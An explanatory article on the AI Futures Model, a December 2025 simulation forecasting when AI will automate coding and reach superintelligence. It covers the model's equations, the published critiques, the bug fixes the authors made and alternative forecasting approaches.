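# The AI Futures Model, the AI 2027 authors' December 2025 model of AI timelines and takeoff

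## What the model forecasts, and the criticised models it replaced

The AI Futures Model is a computer simulation of how AI might speed up its own development. It forecasts when AI will reach a series of milestones, from the full automation of coding at a leading AI company to superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead and Alex Kastner built it at the AI Futures Project, a small research group funded by donations and grants, and the group published it on 31 December 2025. In April 2025 the same group had drawn wide attention with AI 2027, a scenario in which AI surpasses the best human coders in March 2027 and reaches superintelligence that December. The scenario drew on two quantitative models, one for timelines and one for takeoff (the period from automated coding to superintelligence). The new model covers both, and it forecasts full coding automation about three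 to five years later than the old timelines model did.

A single run produces one trajectory, which shows how far AI can automate and accelerate research on AI software over time. The run depends on parameters such as how fast a company's computing power grows and how quickly good research ideas become harder to find. Nobody knows these values, so the program runs many times, each time drawing them at random from ranges that the authors chose. The forecast is the spread of dates across the runs. Data support only some of the ranges. The rest are intuitive guesses, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the post that introduced the model. Readers can enter their own estimates on the model's website.

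### Concepts and milestones

The model measures progress in effective compute, which combines gains from hardware and training methods in one measure. An AI's effective compute is the training compute a company would need to match it using only methods available on a fixed reference date. If a new system uses twice the training compute of a 2025 system and its training methods are three times as efficient, it has six times the effective compute of the 2025 system.

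The authors convert effective compute into coding ability using the time horizon, a measure from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a human. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, meaning it succeeded at about 80% of tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. Unlike METR, the AI Futures Project also requires the AI to work as fast as the human and within a comparable budget.

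Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up work. Coding uplift covers only coding, while AI R&D uplift covers all software research. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, imagined AI that made coding about 100 times faster but guessed that research overall would go only five times faster, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and interpret the results. Much of the remaining work requires research taste, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Given the same chips and equally good programmers, a team with better taste gets more out of each experiment.

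Each milestone has an operational test, usually a thought experiment in which someone drops the AI into the present day.

| Milestone | Test |
| --- | --- |
| Automated Coder (AC) | Using 5% of the company's compute, it replaces all the human coders, and work goes as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. |
| Superhuman Coder (SC) | Using 5% of its compute, the company can run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer. |
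| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Using 1% of the company's compute, it shows the research taste of a staff in which everyone is as good as the top researcher. It must also qualify as an AC. |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | With a large tech company's resources and three months to prepare, it can fully automate 95% of US remote jobs. It need not do them all at once, but must manage any 10% of them on half the country's AI compute. |
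| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | With the same resources and preparation, it does 95% of those jobs at a level above the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. |

The new model's main milestone is AC, which replaces the old model's SC. An AC can be much less efficient than an SC because it only has to replace existing staff. The "twice the gap" in the ASI test is measured in standard deviations: if the best human is 2.5 above the median, an ASI is 7.5 above it. The authors call their translation from research ability to general ability very rough, so the TED-AI and ASI dates are less reliable than the AC dates.

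### The models of April 2025

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) used two methods to estimate when an SC would arrive. The time-horizon-extension model started from Claude's 15-minute time horizon and estimated how long it would take to reach the level an SC needs. Lifland put that level at ten years of human work, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years, and Jurkovic put it at six weeks. Both forecasters started from a doubling time of 4.5 months.

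Getting from 15 minutes to ten working years takes about 16 doublings, or roughly six years at a steady 4.5 months each. But Lifland gave 45% probability, and Jurkovic 40%, to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last and the same 16 doublings take about three years. The model added a few months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, subtracted about a month because companies have unreleased models, and shortened the remaining time to reflect AI's growing help with research. Both forecasters got a median of 2027.

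The benchmarks-and-gaps model started instead with RE-Bench, a METR test of realistic AI research engineering tasks. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best humans on it, then added the months needed to cross the gaps between that test and real work, such as handling huge codebases or working without ready-made feedback. Lifland's median was 2028 and Jurkovic's was 2027, while professional forecasters from FutureSearch arrived at 2032.

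For takeoff, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers alone would need for each step from SC to superintelligence, then shortened that time to account for the speedup from AI at each level. Assuming an SC in March 2027, their median estimate for all the steps together was about one year.

### titotal's critique and the team's reply

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist, published a long critique of the timelines model after working through its code. Lifland had revised the model in May, which moved his two medians to 2029 and 2030, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied. The authors replied in a comment at the time, then at length in December in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They rejected most of the charges, accepted several, and paid titotal $500 under a bounty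 scheme for finding errors.

The main object of titotal's criticism was the superexponential curve, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last, so the horizon reaches infinity on a definite date. The write-up offered little to justify such a curve, in titotal's view. The April version gave no reason for choosing 10% and attached no uncertainty to it. Lifland and Jurkovic had supported the curve by noting that companies now release models sooner after training them, but this weakens their case, because it makes progress look faster on a graph of release dates than it really is.

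The team withdrew that argument and admitted that its thinking had been underdeveloped, but it now thinks 45% was too low. Its central argument is that an AI better than humans at coding tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if such an AI arrives at some finite level of effective compute, the time horizon must grow faster than exponentially at some point before then. This argument depends on defining a task's length by how long humans take. If length instead means intrinsic difficulty, there may always be tasks beyond even a very capable AI.

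I find the argument reasonable, but it shows only that the curve bends somewhere, and the date of automated coding depends on where it bends.

Lifland judged how hard successive doublings should be without looking at what his answers implied for the formula. They implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last between hours and weeks, and about 30% easier between weeks and years, which no single fixed percentage can match. The December 2025 model still kept the formula, with a median of 8% per doubling, but now applied it to the effective compute each doubling requires. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing this percentage alone can move the AC date from 2028 to 2049.

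titotal also showed that the starting horizon hardly matters on such a curve. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and a 10% reduction each time, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, wherever the horizon begins. A Reddit user had reset the start from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, though the median moved out to 2035. The required horizon loses much of its influence for the same reason. Lifland's ten years is about 80 times Jurkovic's six weeks, yet on the superexponential path the difference adds less than eight months.

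The team replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. In effect, the whole curve should shift to the right. This answers the nanosecond example, but it means that two inputs the code treated as separate have to be changed together. The December 2025 model uses the same function, so it has the same property.

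titotal found an error in how the old model handled speedups before full automation. The model assumed that AI at the time made research about 1.1 times as fast as normal and that a superhuman coder (SC) would make it 8.5 times as fast in Lifland's median case, then interpolated between the two. titotal ran the calculation backwards and got a factor of about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean that AI tools were slowing researchers down. Jurkovic's own estimate was that the tools of 2022–2024 had made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster.

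The team traced this to a bug. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part of the speedup above 1, which would have given 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.87, halfway to an SC. The code instead interpolated the whole multiplier and got √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.06, so simulated progress accelerated far too early. Fixing the bug alone made the median SC date nine months later. The December 2025 model replaced this part with a more detailed simulation of research automation, and the authors checked the speedups it gives for the past against their own estimates.

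Other complaints were about mismatches between the code and the write-up. The curve that Lifland and Jurkovic fitted to RE-Bench scores put saturation in 2026, but the simulation instead used dates that the forecasters entered by hand. Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal first wrote that the write-up left these dates out, then retracted the claim. The team defended adjusting a fitted trend by judgement, clarified the text, and basically agreed that the RE-Bench stage had served no purpose. The December 2025 model has no RE-Bench stage.

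A widely shared graph caused further problems because its line, which showed time horizons climbing towards an SC in March 2027, did not come from the timelines model. Kokotajlo and the writer Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, had cited new METR results that landed near the line as support for the forecast. According to the graph's caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, while the model used 10%. When Lifland compared the line with actual model runs that reached an SC in the same month, it lay at the edge of them. The team apologised and said it should have used a real trajectory or labelled the line more clearly. It added that the line ran above the model's central path for 2025, so a comparison with the model itself would have made the new results look like stronger evidence for short timelines. This is a fair point about the direction of the error, but readers still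 could not judge the model's fit from the graph. Well after the critique, the team found a further bug in the code, which had made each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon. The December 2025 model addresses the underlying problem with a web app that displays its actual trajectories, including their path through past years.

titotal's broadest objection was that many curves fit the same few data points. METR's series then had 11. Six curves, each with a plausible story attached, gave dates for an SC that ranged from within a year to never. In one comparison, two curves with three parameters each fitted the past about equally well, but for 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. From this titotal concluded that adding parameters makes such a forecast worse, and that people should not base life decisions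 on it.

The team agreed about the curves, writing that this part of the critique "would have been very at home on our own blog", but disagreed about what follows from it. Someone deciding whether to go to law school is already betting on how soon AI will transform the job market, and Lifland would rather make that bet with an explicit model, adjusted by judgement, than with judgement alone. Leaving a factor out of the model would only make the guess about it less visible. This argument supports publishing a model more than it supports any particular date. The December 2025 model still has the problem, because its coding forecast extends METR's series along a curve whose shape the authors had to choose largely by judgement.

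The team also calculated that, in the time-horizon version, fixing everything that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had raised, along with making a few small improvements of its own, moved Lifland's median SC date from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of an SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The only direct correction the team credits to titotal is the nine-month interpolation fix.

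While building the new model, the authors corrected two deeper faults that they do not credit the critique with finding. The old timelines model treated labour as the only input to software progress, leaving out experiment compute, the computing power a company uses for research experiments. The authors had also unknowingly assumed that software research never runs into diminishing returns. In that model, if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, software efficiency would permanently grow twice as fast, however hard new ideas became to find.

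## How the model dates the automation of coding

The new model adds experiment compute and diminishing returns in a loop of equations. At each step of simulated time, the program calculates how much coding humans and AI can do together, how much experimenting that coding supports, and how far the resulting research improves the company's software. Better software makes the AI more capable, so it can do more of the coding in the next step. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, summarised the equations in a comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the version of the model's launch post on the forum LessWrong.

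### One step of the simulation

The leading company's compute and human workforce come from outside the loop. The authors projected both quantities years ahead and expect their growth to slow, because chip production, investment, recruitment and energy may all run into limits. Kwa approximated the compute projection for a model of his own, in which compute doubles in 2030 and its growth slows gradually to 25% a year by 2058.

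The program gives fixed shares of the compute to training, experiments and running AI coders. Kwa asked why the company would not divide the compute optimally. One author replied that "optimal" is hard to define here, and that a company that wanted the best possible AI at the end of the year would use all its compute for experiments until one particular day, then switch it all to training.

The program then finds the share of coding tasks that AI can do. This share, A, follows an S-shaped logistic curve as effective compute E grows:

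A = 1.05 / (1 + e^(−v(log E − log M))), up to a maximum of 1

M is the effective compute at the curve's midpoint, and v sets how steep the curve is. An ordinary logistic curve approaches but never reaches 100%, so humans would always have some coding left to do. With a ceiling of 105%, the curve crosses 100% where an ordinary one would be at about 95%. Kwa calls the 105% somewhat arbitrary.

Each task i receives labour from humans and AI:

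Gᵢ = Hᵢ + ηᵢ × Cᵢ

Hᵢ is human labour, Cᵢ is the compute that runs AI coders on the task, and ηᵢ is the labour that each unit of compute yields. It is zero until AI becomes capable enough for the task, and afterwards it rises with effective compute, so AI keeps getting more efficient at work it can already do. The program spreads people and compute across the tasks in the most productive way and adds up the result:

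L = (∫₀¹ Gᵢ^(−2) di)^(−1/2)

Economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function. The exponent of −2 means that extra work on one task does little to make up for a shortage on another. Suppose AI does half the tasks at almost no cost, and the human coders move to the other half, doubling the labour there. Total coding labour L then rises by a factor of 2.8, compared with 2 if tasks could not substitute for each other at all. At 90% automation the factors are about 32 and 10, so most of the speedup comes late.

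The authors describe this technique as a standard way to model automation, but not necessarily a good one. They think it would be more accurate to model how engineers delegate work to AI agents and review it, but they did not finish such a model in time. Kwa's summary also mentions the worry that AI may be adding low-value work as well as replacing human work. The model does not distinguish between the two. By one estimate, AI already wrote more than 70% of Anthropic's code in October 2025, but most of that code had little value.

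Extra coders working in parallel bring diminishing returns, so the program takes the square root of L. Four times as many coders therefore count as the same coders working twice as fast. Experiment compute has diminishing returns too, with an exponent of 0.65, so ten times the compute counts as about 4.5 times. A second substitution function combines the two into experiment throughput X:

X = (α × Q^ρ + (1 − α) × P^ρ)^(1/ρ)

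P is coding labour and Q is experiment compute, both after diminishing returns, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. The median value of ρ is −0.155. Because ρ is negative, fixed experiment compute limits throughput even with unlimited coding labour. That limit is uncertain, and the authors' 90% interval for how much faster research would go with infinitely many coders runs from 2 to 201 times.

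Finally, research improves software efficiency S, and multiplying S by training compute gives effective compute:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × T × X

E = S × training compute

T is research taste, which multiplies the value of experiments. Dividing the first equation by S shows that software efficiency grows at a rate of T × X / S^β. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β were 1, research effort would have to double each time software efficiency doubled to keep the growth rate steady. The April 2025 timelines model in effect set β to zero.

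### How time horizon sets the target

These equations describe how fast AI improves, but not how capable it must be to do all of the coding. In the December 2025 version, the authors set that level with METR's time horizon, which the model uses for nothing else. They simulated progress driven by human researchers alone to estimate the effective compute behind AI systems released on different dates. They matched those estimates to the systems' measured time horizons and extrapolated the relationship to the horizon an Automated Coder (AC) would need. This gave the effective compute at which the automation curve reaches 100%. Their estimate of present-day coding uplift fixed the rest of the curve.

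The authors disagree widely about the horizon an AC needs. Lifland's estimate is about 125 years of human work. Kwa called both 125 years and three years "complete overkill" for automating enough coding that experiments and research taste become the bottleneck. One of Lifland's co-authors, apparently Kokotajlo, agreed that 125 years was overkill and had chosen a lower value. In the launch post, Kokotajlo wondered whether a month might be enough or whether it would take 100 years. Another commenter defended very long horizons as allowing for tacit knowledge, which short test tasks do not require.

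Going from three years to 125 years takes 5.4 doublings. If each doubling took 5.5 months, which is one author's median for the current doubling time, the difference would delay the AC by about two and a half years. The delay would be shorter if doublings get easier.

It is also unclear what a horizon of several years means. METR (2026) notes that all its test tasks are self-contained, while most human projects that last months involve working with other people. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace someone on a three-year project only if a manager gives it the usual feedback, or it might be able to do the whole job alone. None of METR's tasks involve back-and-forth with a human, so it is impossible to tell which from its data.

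The shape of the curve matters more than the required horizon. The authors argue, as before, for a superexponential curve because they expect AI to eventually beat humans at tasks of every length. As Kokotajlo explains time horizons, an AI is the better choice for an employer on tasks much shorter than its horizon, and a human is the better choice on much longer ones. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that even a superintelligence is a finite system, so its horizon might pass 10,000 years and still be finite. But if an employer would never choose a human, however long the task, Kokotajlo's crossover point no longer exists. He accepts that the horizon might jump suddenly instead of rising smoothly. Since nobody would know when to expect the jump, he thinks the probability that it has happened should still rise fairly smoothly over time.

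METR's measurements have been rising faster since 2024, which could be an early sign of superexponential growth. Kokotajlo leans against this reading in the launch post, because other benchmarks also sped up and nobody expects those to be superexponential. He thinks the speedup more likely came from companies rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding its successes on practice tasks. Companies cannot keep scaling it up at that pace once it takes up most of the training budget.

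He also tested how much the choice of curve matters. With his other parameters unchanged, a pure exponential delayed the AC date by five years, to 2034. With the faster recent doubling time of about four months as well, the date was 2030. Kokotajlo doubted that the other parameters should stay fixed, because someone who believes in an exponential should probably also interpret horizons differently and require a different horizon for an AC.

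The shift was larger with the website's default settings. When one of the authors made each doubling only 1% easier than the last, the AC arrived in January 2040. Lengthening the current doubling time to 9.5 months instead had almost the same effect. Kwa's range of 2028 to 2049 came from changing how much easier each doubling gets, and METR's note says there is little data to estimate this parameter. Kokotajlo's result with a four-month doubling time shows that a recent change in the trend can offset much of the parameter's effect, so debates about the shape of the curve should also consider its current slope.

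A commenter on the launch post objected to plotting horizons against effective compute. The commenter argued that until AI greatly speeds up research, a straight line over calendar time would predict better than a model of slowing investment and easier doublings, and that a similar attempt for semiconductors in 1990 would probably have made forecasts worse. Another comment cited Nagy and colleagues (2013), who compared the two approaches on 62 technologies. Tying progress to cumulative production did slightly better than tying it to time, but the difference was small because production usually grows exponentially. The two approaches should give different forecasts when inputs slow down, as the AI Futures Model projects they will.

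### Where the five-year delay comes from

The time-horizon curve explains little of the gap between the new forecast and the old one. With median parameters, the old time-horizon model put a Superhuman Coder (SC) in January 2027 on a superexponential curve, or September 2028 on an exponential one. The new model puts it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke down the five-year difference between the two superexponential versions:

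| Change | Approximate delay |
| --- | --- |
| Updated parameters, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
| Less speedup from AI before it reaches SC | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in compute and human labour | 1 year |
| Experiment compute added as an input | 1 year |

The two-year item comes partly from adding diminishing returns to software research, which reduces the benefit of early speedups. The new model also gives smaller speedups for AI partway to an SC. About half of that reduction comes from fixing the interpolation bug described above, and the other half from replacing an interpolation method that gave larger speedups even without the bug.

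Most of the delay comes from corrections to the model, some of which the authors could have made in April 2025. They attribute 0.6 years of it to new evidence that 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than their old median parameters predicted. They note that this leaves out a strong result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at the 50% success rate.

All these figures compare single runs that use Lifland's median estimates, so they do not measure how far the authors changed their minds. When the group published AI 2027, Kokotajlo's overall median for an SC was 2028. Lifland's was already 2030, because he expected the model to have unknown faults.

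### A model with eight parameters

Kwa thought that time horizon was too poorly defined to support such a sensitive parameter, and in February 2026 he published an alternative through METR. It has 8 parameters, while the AI Futures Model has 33, and it does not use time horizons:

dS/dt = (H / (1 − f))^a × C^z × S^(1−β)

Here f is the share of AI research and development that AI has automated, H is human labour, C is compute, and a and z set the returns to labour and compute. People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, so when AI has automated half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. The share f follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of effective compute, so it approaches 100% but never reaches it.

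Kwa assumed that tasks cannot substitute for each other, that some work always remains for humans, and that nothing grows superexponentially apart from its inputs. These assumptions tend to delay automation. Kwa also assumed that labour and compute can replace each other more easily than in the AI Futures Model, so unlimited compute would bring unlimited progress, which tends to make automation arrive sooner. Kwa started with software efficiency improving by a factor of five a year and AI able to automate between 25% and 50% of the work.

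The median simulation passes 99% automation in 2032, though Kwa gives mid-2032 in one place and late 2032 in another. By 2035, most runs have research output 300 to 3,000 times higher. The date of 99% automation depends most on how quickly ideas become harder to find and how much more capable AI must become to automate additional tasks. Strongly diminishing returns alone (β = 0.9) delay it only to 2034. Kwa found that it falls after 2036 only if going from 50% to 73% automation also takes more than a 37-fold increase in effective compute.

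This suggests that a forecast for the early 2030s does not depend on superexponential time horizons. But Kwa's model is weak independent support for the AI Futures Model, because its compute projection after 2030 approximates that model's, and he took many parameters from existing models and conversations with other people. He wrote the model in about 15 hours and puts little weight on the exact date. He could not test it properly on the past, because AI had automated very little research before 2025. Its milestone, 99% automation of all AI research, also differs from an AC because it covers more than coding but leaves 1% of the work to people.

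### Coding uplift and revenue

The AI Futures team had similar doubts about time horizons. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he would rather extrapolate coding uplift if the data existed. He also worried that METR would have to stop measuring horizons by 2027, because long tasks cost so much to build and test on humans. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added coding uplift and AI company revenue as alternative ways to set the effective compute an AC needs.

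The authors now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift. They use uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means AI gives no speedup. The simplest version assumes this quantity grows exponentially, so it needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo's medians are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an AC. Uplift minus 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, these medians put the AC in May 2028.

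Estimates of the starting uplift vary widely. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The average in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff was 4. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, a starting uplift of 1.2 would put the AC in May 2029, and 4 would put it in September 2027. His rough lower bound, 1.04, would put it in spring 2030. These dates are much closer together than those from the horizon growth parameter, which is an advantage of the method.

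The evidence for the doubling time is weaker. Anthropic's surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened it to about 3.5 months because the later survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of the company's long-term trend. The surveys also reported different statistics. The earlier figure was a median among 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the later one was a geometric mean. Employees may also overestimate their own speedup, though this affects the doubling time only if the bias changes over time. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who thought progress was slower.

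A reader raised a more basic problem in the comments on the AI Futures Project's update. Uplift measures how much faster humans work with AI, but an AC has to work without them, and a team can speed up enormously while still depending on a few people. The full model addresses this with an automation curve, which the AI Futures Project fits to today's uplift and its doubling time. The curve then shows where AI alone could replace the human coders, which in the median case is at an uplift of 32. This answers the objection only if the curve passes 100%. The model guarantees that it will by assuming a ceiling of 105%, but that assumption cannot be tested with present-day uplift data.

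The revenue anchor relates the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score across many benchmarks. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The model extends that relationship and uses a guess of how much revenue a company would have when it first reached an AC. Reported revenue is more reliable than staff estimates of their own uplift, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much compute goes to serving customers. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, but the model uses a median current rate of five to seven times a year because its authors expect growth to slow.

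The August update also fixed an error in the time-horizon method. The original version assumed that AI was barely speeding up current progress. As AI began to speed up research noticeably, this assumption made the model underestimate how much effective compute had produced recent gains in time horizon, and so predict the AC too early.

All three anchors gave nearly the same date with Kokotajlo's parameters, which he had guessed without working out the dates first. The agreement struck him and made him slightly more confident. Lifland, however, looked at the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift parameters, and the authors admit that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. The three methods also share the same equations and the same projections of compute and labour. The team had not updated those projections since December 2025, and Halstead had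 since come to expect more spending on AI infrastructure than they assume, which would make all three dates too late.

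## How the model gets from automated coding to superintelligence

Once AI writes all the code, better coding soon stops helping much, because experiment compute becomes the bottleneck. From then on, the company speeds up AI progress mainly by adding chips or improving its research taste, so taste largely determines how fast takeoff goes.

A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* doubted that compute is the limit, arguing that a company like Anthropic could perhaps double its research compute within a year. The equations allow for this, but with an exponent of 0.65 on compute, doubling it raises throughput by at most 57%.

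The stage after the Automated Coder (AC) ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), and the last stage runs from the SAR to superintelligence. The model places a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) partway through the last stage. The SIAR is better than the company's best human researcher by twice the gap between that researcher and the company's median researcher.

### How research taste grows

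In the model, research taste among humans is lognormal, so each standard deviation multiplies the value of a researcher's experiments by the same factor. The median researcher has a taste of 1. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations higher, gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment, so each standard deviation multiplies that value by about 1.5.

AI taste is measured on the same scale and rises by a set number of standard deviations each time effective compute grows by a given factor. AI replaces the human researchers it surpasses, starting with the weakest, and the company's overall taste is the average across the humans and AIs choosing experiments. Kwa notes in his summary of the equations that this average rises slowly at first, while AI replaces only the worst researchers, and faster once the whole company relies on AI's taste.

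With Kokotajlo's default settings, the model predicts that AI will make coding about ten times faster in May 2030, and that its research taste will then equal that of the median researcher at an AI company. Kokotajlo thought this sounded about right.

How fast taste rises after that depends on a parameter called the taste slope. The authors estimated it from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures. This evidence is indirect, and they disagree about what it implies. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland gave his median slope as 2.1 and Kokotajlo's as 3.0, and called this by far the most important parameter for takeoff. Changing only the slope from Kokotajlo's value to Lifland's lengthened the time from AC to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years.

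### The taste-only singularity

The AI Futures Model examines whether better research taste alone could keep research accelerating. It considers a company that has fully automated its research but adds no more chips and gains nothing more from coding. Let b be the time one doubling of AI R&D uplift takes, divided by the time the previous doubling took. If b is below 1, the doublings keep getting shorter. This is called a taste-only singularity.

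Two quantities determine b: β, for how quickly ideas get harder to find, and m, the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. The model's equations then give

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

In Lifland's median case, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248, so b = 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1), or about 1.2. Each time software efficiency doubles, maintaining the same growth rate takes 24% more research effort, but taste improves by only 19%. Each doubling of uplift therefore takes about 20% longer than the last.

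Small differences in b have a large effect over many doublings. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take 13 years when b is 1.2 but 19 months when b is 0.7. At 0.7, even an infinite number of doublings would take only 6 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 20 months. No real process can double forever, and the full model includes upper limits on taste. The calculation of b leaves these limits out because they usually have little effect on the time to superintelligence.

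Individual simulations vary widely around the median. With Lifland's parameters, b is below 1 in 38% of them and below 0.7 in 17%, according to the AI Futures Project.

A run with b above 1 can still reach superintelligence, because in the full model the company keeps adding compute. Kwa reported that the median run with Lifland's parameters takes five years to get from AC to superintelligence. Compute growth also makes the length of takeoff depend on when it starts. Kwa noticed that changing the growth of time horizons, which should affect only the date of AC, also lengthened takeoff from 2.7 years to more than four. The two test runs described earlier that delay AC to around the start of 2040 both reach superintelligence about four years and two months after AC. The author who ran them attributed this mainly to compute growing more slowly by then, though a later AC also changes how efficiently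 AI codes when takeoff begins.

Early takeoffs also tend to be fast because the authors built in a correlation between how quickly AI improves at coding and at taste. Among runs that reach a Superhuman Coder (SC) in 2027, 35% have a lower b than the old model's median parameters gave. Kokotajlo is unsure that this pattern is right. Part of him expects a late takeoff to be extremely fast, because companies would have vast amounts of compute by then. The first methods to cross the threshold would probably use that compute inefficiently, leaving a lot of room for improvement.

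### Why takeoff is slower than in AI 2027

The April 2025 takeoff model held compute fixed and gave b a value between 0.64 and 0.78, depending on the stage, so progress accelerated rapidly in its median case. Kokotajlo and Lifland inferred the returns to research from their guess of how long humans alone would need to get from SC to SAR, rather than measuring them directly. In a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that the takeoff forecast had informed how far apart the scenario placed its milestones.

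The new model's median takeoff is longer than the old one's, which the authors attribute mainly to slower improvement in AI research taste. They infer this by elimination, because the old model already included an estimate of how much better top researchers are than median ones, and the new estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find is fairly favourable to fast progress.

Even so, the new model gives a 38% probability that going from SC to superintelligence takes no longer than the old median of about one year. The share of runs with b below 1 is also 38%, but only by coincidence. The 17% of runs with b below 0.7 are a more useful comparison. Many more runs than that match or beat the old pace because growing compute and, to a lesser extent, better coding speed up takeoff beyond what taste alone would do. Growing compute also makes very slow takeoffs less likely, because a run that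 fails to accelerate can stall for a very long time when compute is fixed.

### An estimate from efficiency trends

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden approached the question without modelling taste. They asked how many times software doubles when total research effort to date doubles, a number they call r. If AI does all the research and compute stays fixed, progress accelerates when r is above 1.

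The AI Futures Model starts from the research institute Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for the efficiency of training computer vision systems. It doubles this because more efficient training also produces more capable AI, then raises it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. It then lowers the estimate to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer explore ever larger hardware, and to 1.2 because returns probably worsen over time. The range is 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first.

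Davidson and Houlden's median case accelerates only slightly. With their other median assumptions, each doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the last. In Lifland's median case, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 5% more time. The units differ, because Davidson and Houlden count improvements in AI's abilities as extra copies of the AI, but both medians are close to the line between speeding up and slowing down. The evidence doesn't settle which side of the line is right, and a modest change to any one of Davidson and Houlden's adjustments would move their median across it.

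The AI Futures team considers research taste a more natural unit than extra workers, expects it to drive most of any explosion, and prefers a model that includes growing compute. Davidson and Houlden's trends have the advantage of measuring software progress directly, while the taste slope comes from AI's progress at other skills. Their rough calculation gives about a 20% chance of a faster explosion than the AI 2027 median. Since they hold compute fixed, the best comparison is the 17% of AI Futures Model runs that have b below 0.7.

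### Where the takeoff model is weakest

The taste formula extrapolates far beyond any human researcher. An SIAR is about nine standard deviations above the median, three times as far as the top human, and the formula gives it about 50 times the median researcher's value per experiment. Kwa had no idea whether someone that far above the median could find ideas 50 times better. One of the authors replied that the model's limits on taste keep its growth below a pure exponential, and cited a survey with 12 responses in which a standard deviation was worth about as much near the top of the human range as across its whole upper half. The survey gives the formula a little support within the human range, but two-thirds of the distance from the median to an SIAR is outside that range.

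Another commenter on the launch post objected that researchers learn which experiments are worth running from earlier experiments, and that this knowledge goes out of date as the field moves on, so taste is not a general ability. On this view, reading every textbook would give an AI a good start but would not keep its taste current. If so, scarce experiment compute would also slow the growth of taste, making a taste-only singularity less likely. A different commenter used a similar idea to argue that human researchers' taste should improve faster, because AI coding tools let them run more experiments. The model includes neither effect, because AI taste depends only on effective compute and human taste stays fixed.

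The model also leaves out any benefit from humans and AI combining their judgement. Kwa suspected that averaging undervalues the best researchers, who can set the direction for everyone else. The authors had planned to change the averaging but ran out of time.

Rapid progress may not require superhuman taste. Kwa's eight-parameter model for METR also forecasts an enormous rise in research output, though it has no separate term for taste. But it assumes that labour and compute can more easily substitute for each other, which removes the bottleneck that makes taste so important in the AI Futures Model.

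The experiment equation may fail at these extremes too. Its parameters come from estimates about human teams, such as how much faster they would work with ten times the compute or unlimited coding labour. Kwa pointed out that superhuman researchers might find ways to run experiments with less compute, or coordinate better than people do. An author agreed that AI labour should ideally have its own penalty for working in parallel. Other omissions could make takeoff slower. Kokotajlo wants to look more closely at steps that must happen one after another. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists a July 2026 report on how limits to parallel work could delay a singularity even after AI has automated research.

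The model also leaves out chip design, chip production and wider economic growth driven by AI. The authors say this makes its probability of a takeoff within ten years too low. Hardware takes longer to improve than software, but Lifland thinks automation might make a substantial difference within a year. The omission matters most in runs where b is above 1, because they depend on extra compute. Halstead corrects for it with a manual adjustment that randomly limits the time from AC to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) in each run to two, five or ten years, or leaves it unlimited.

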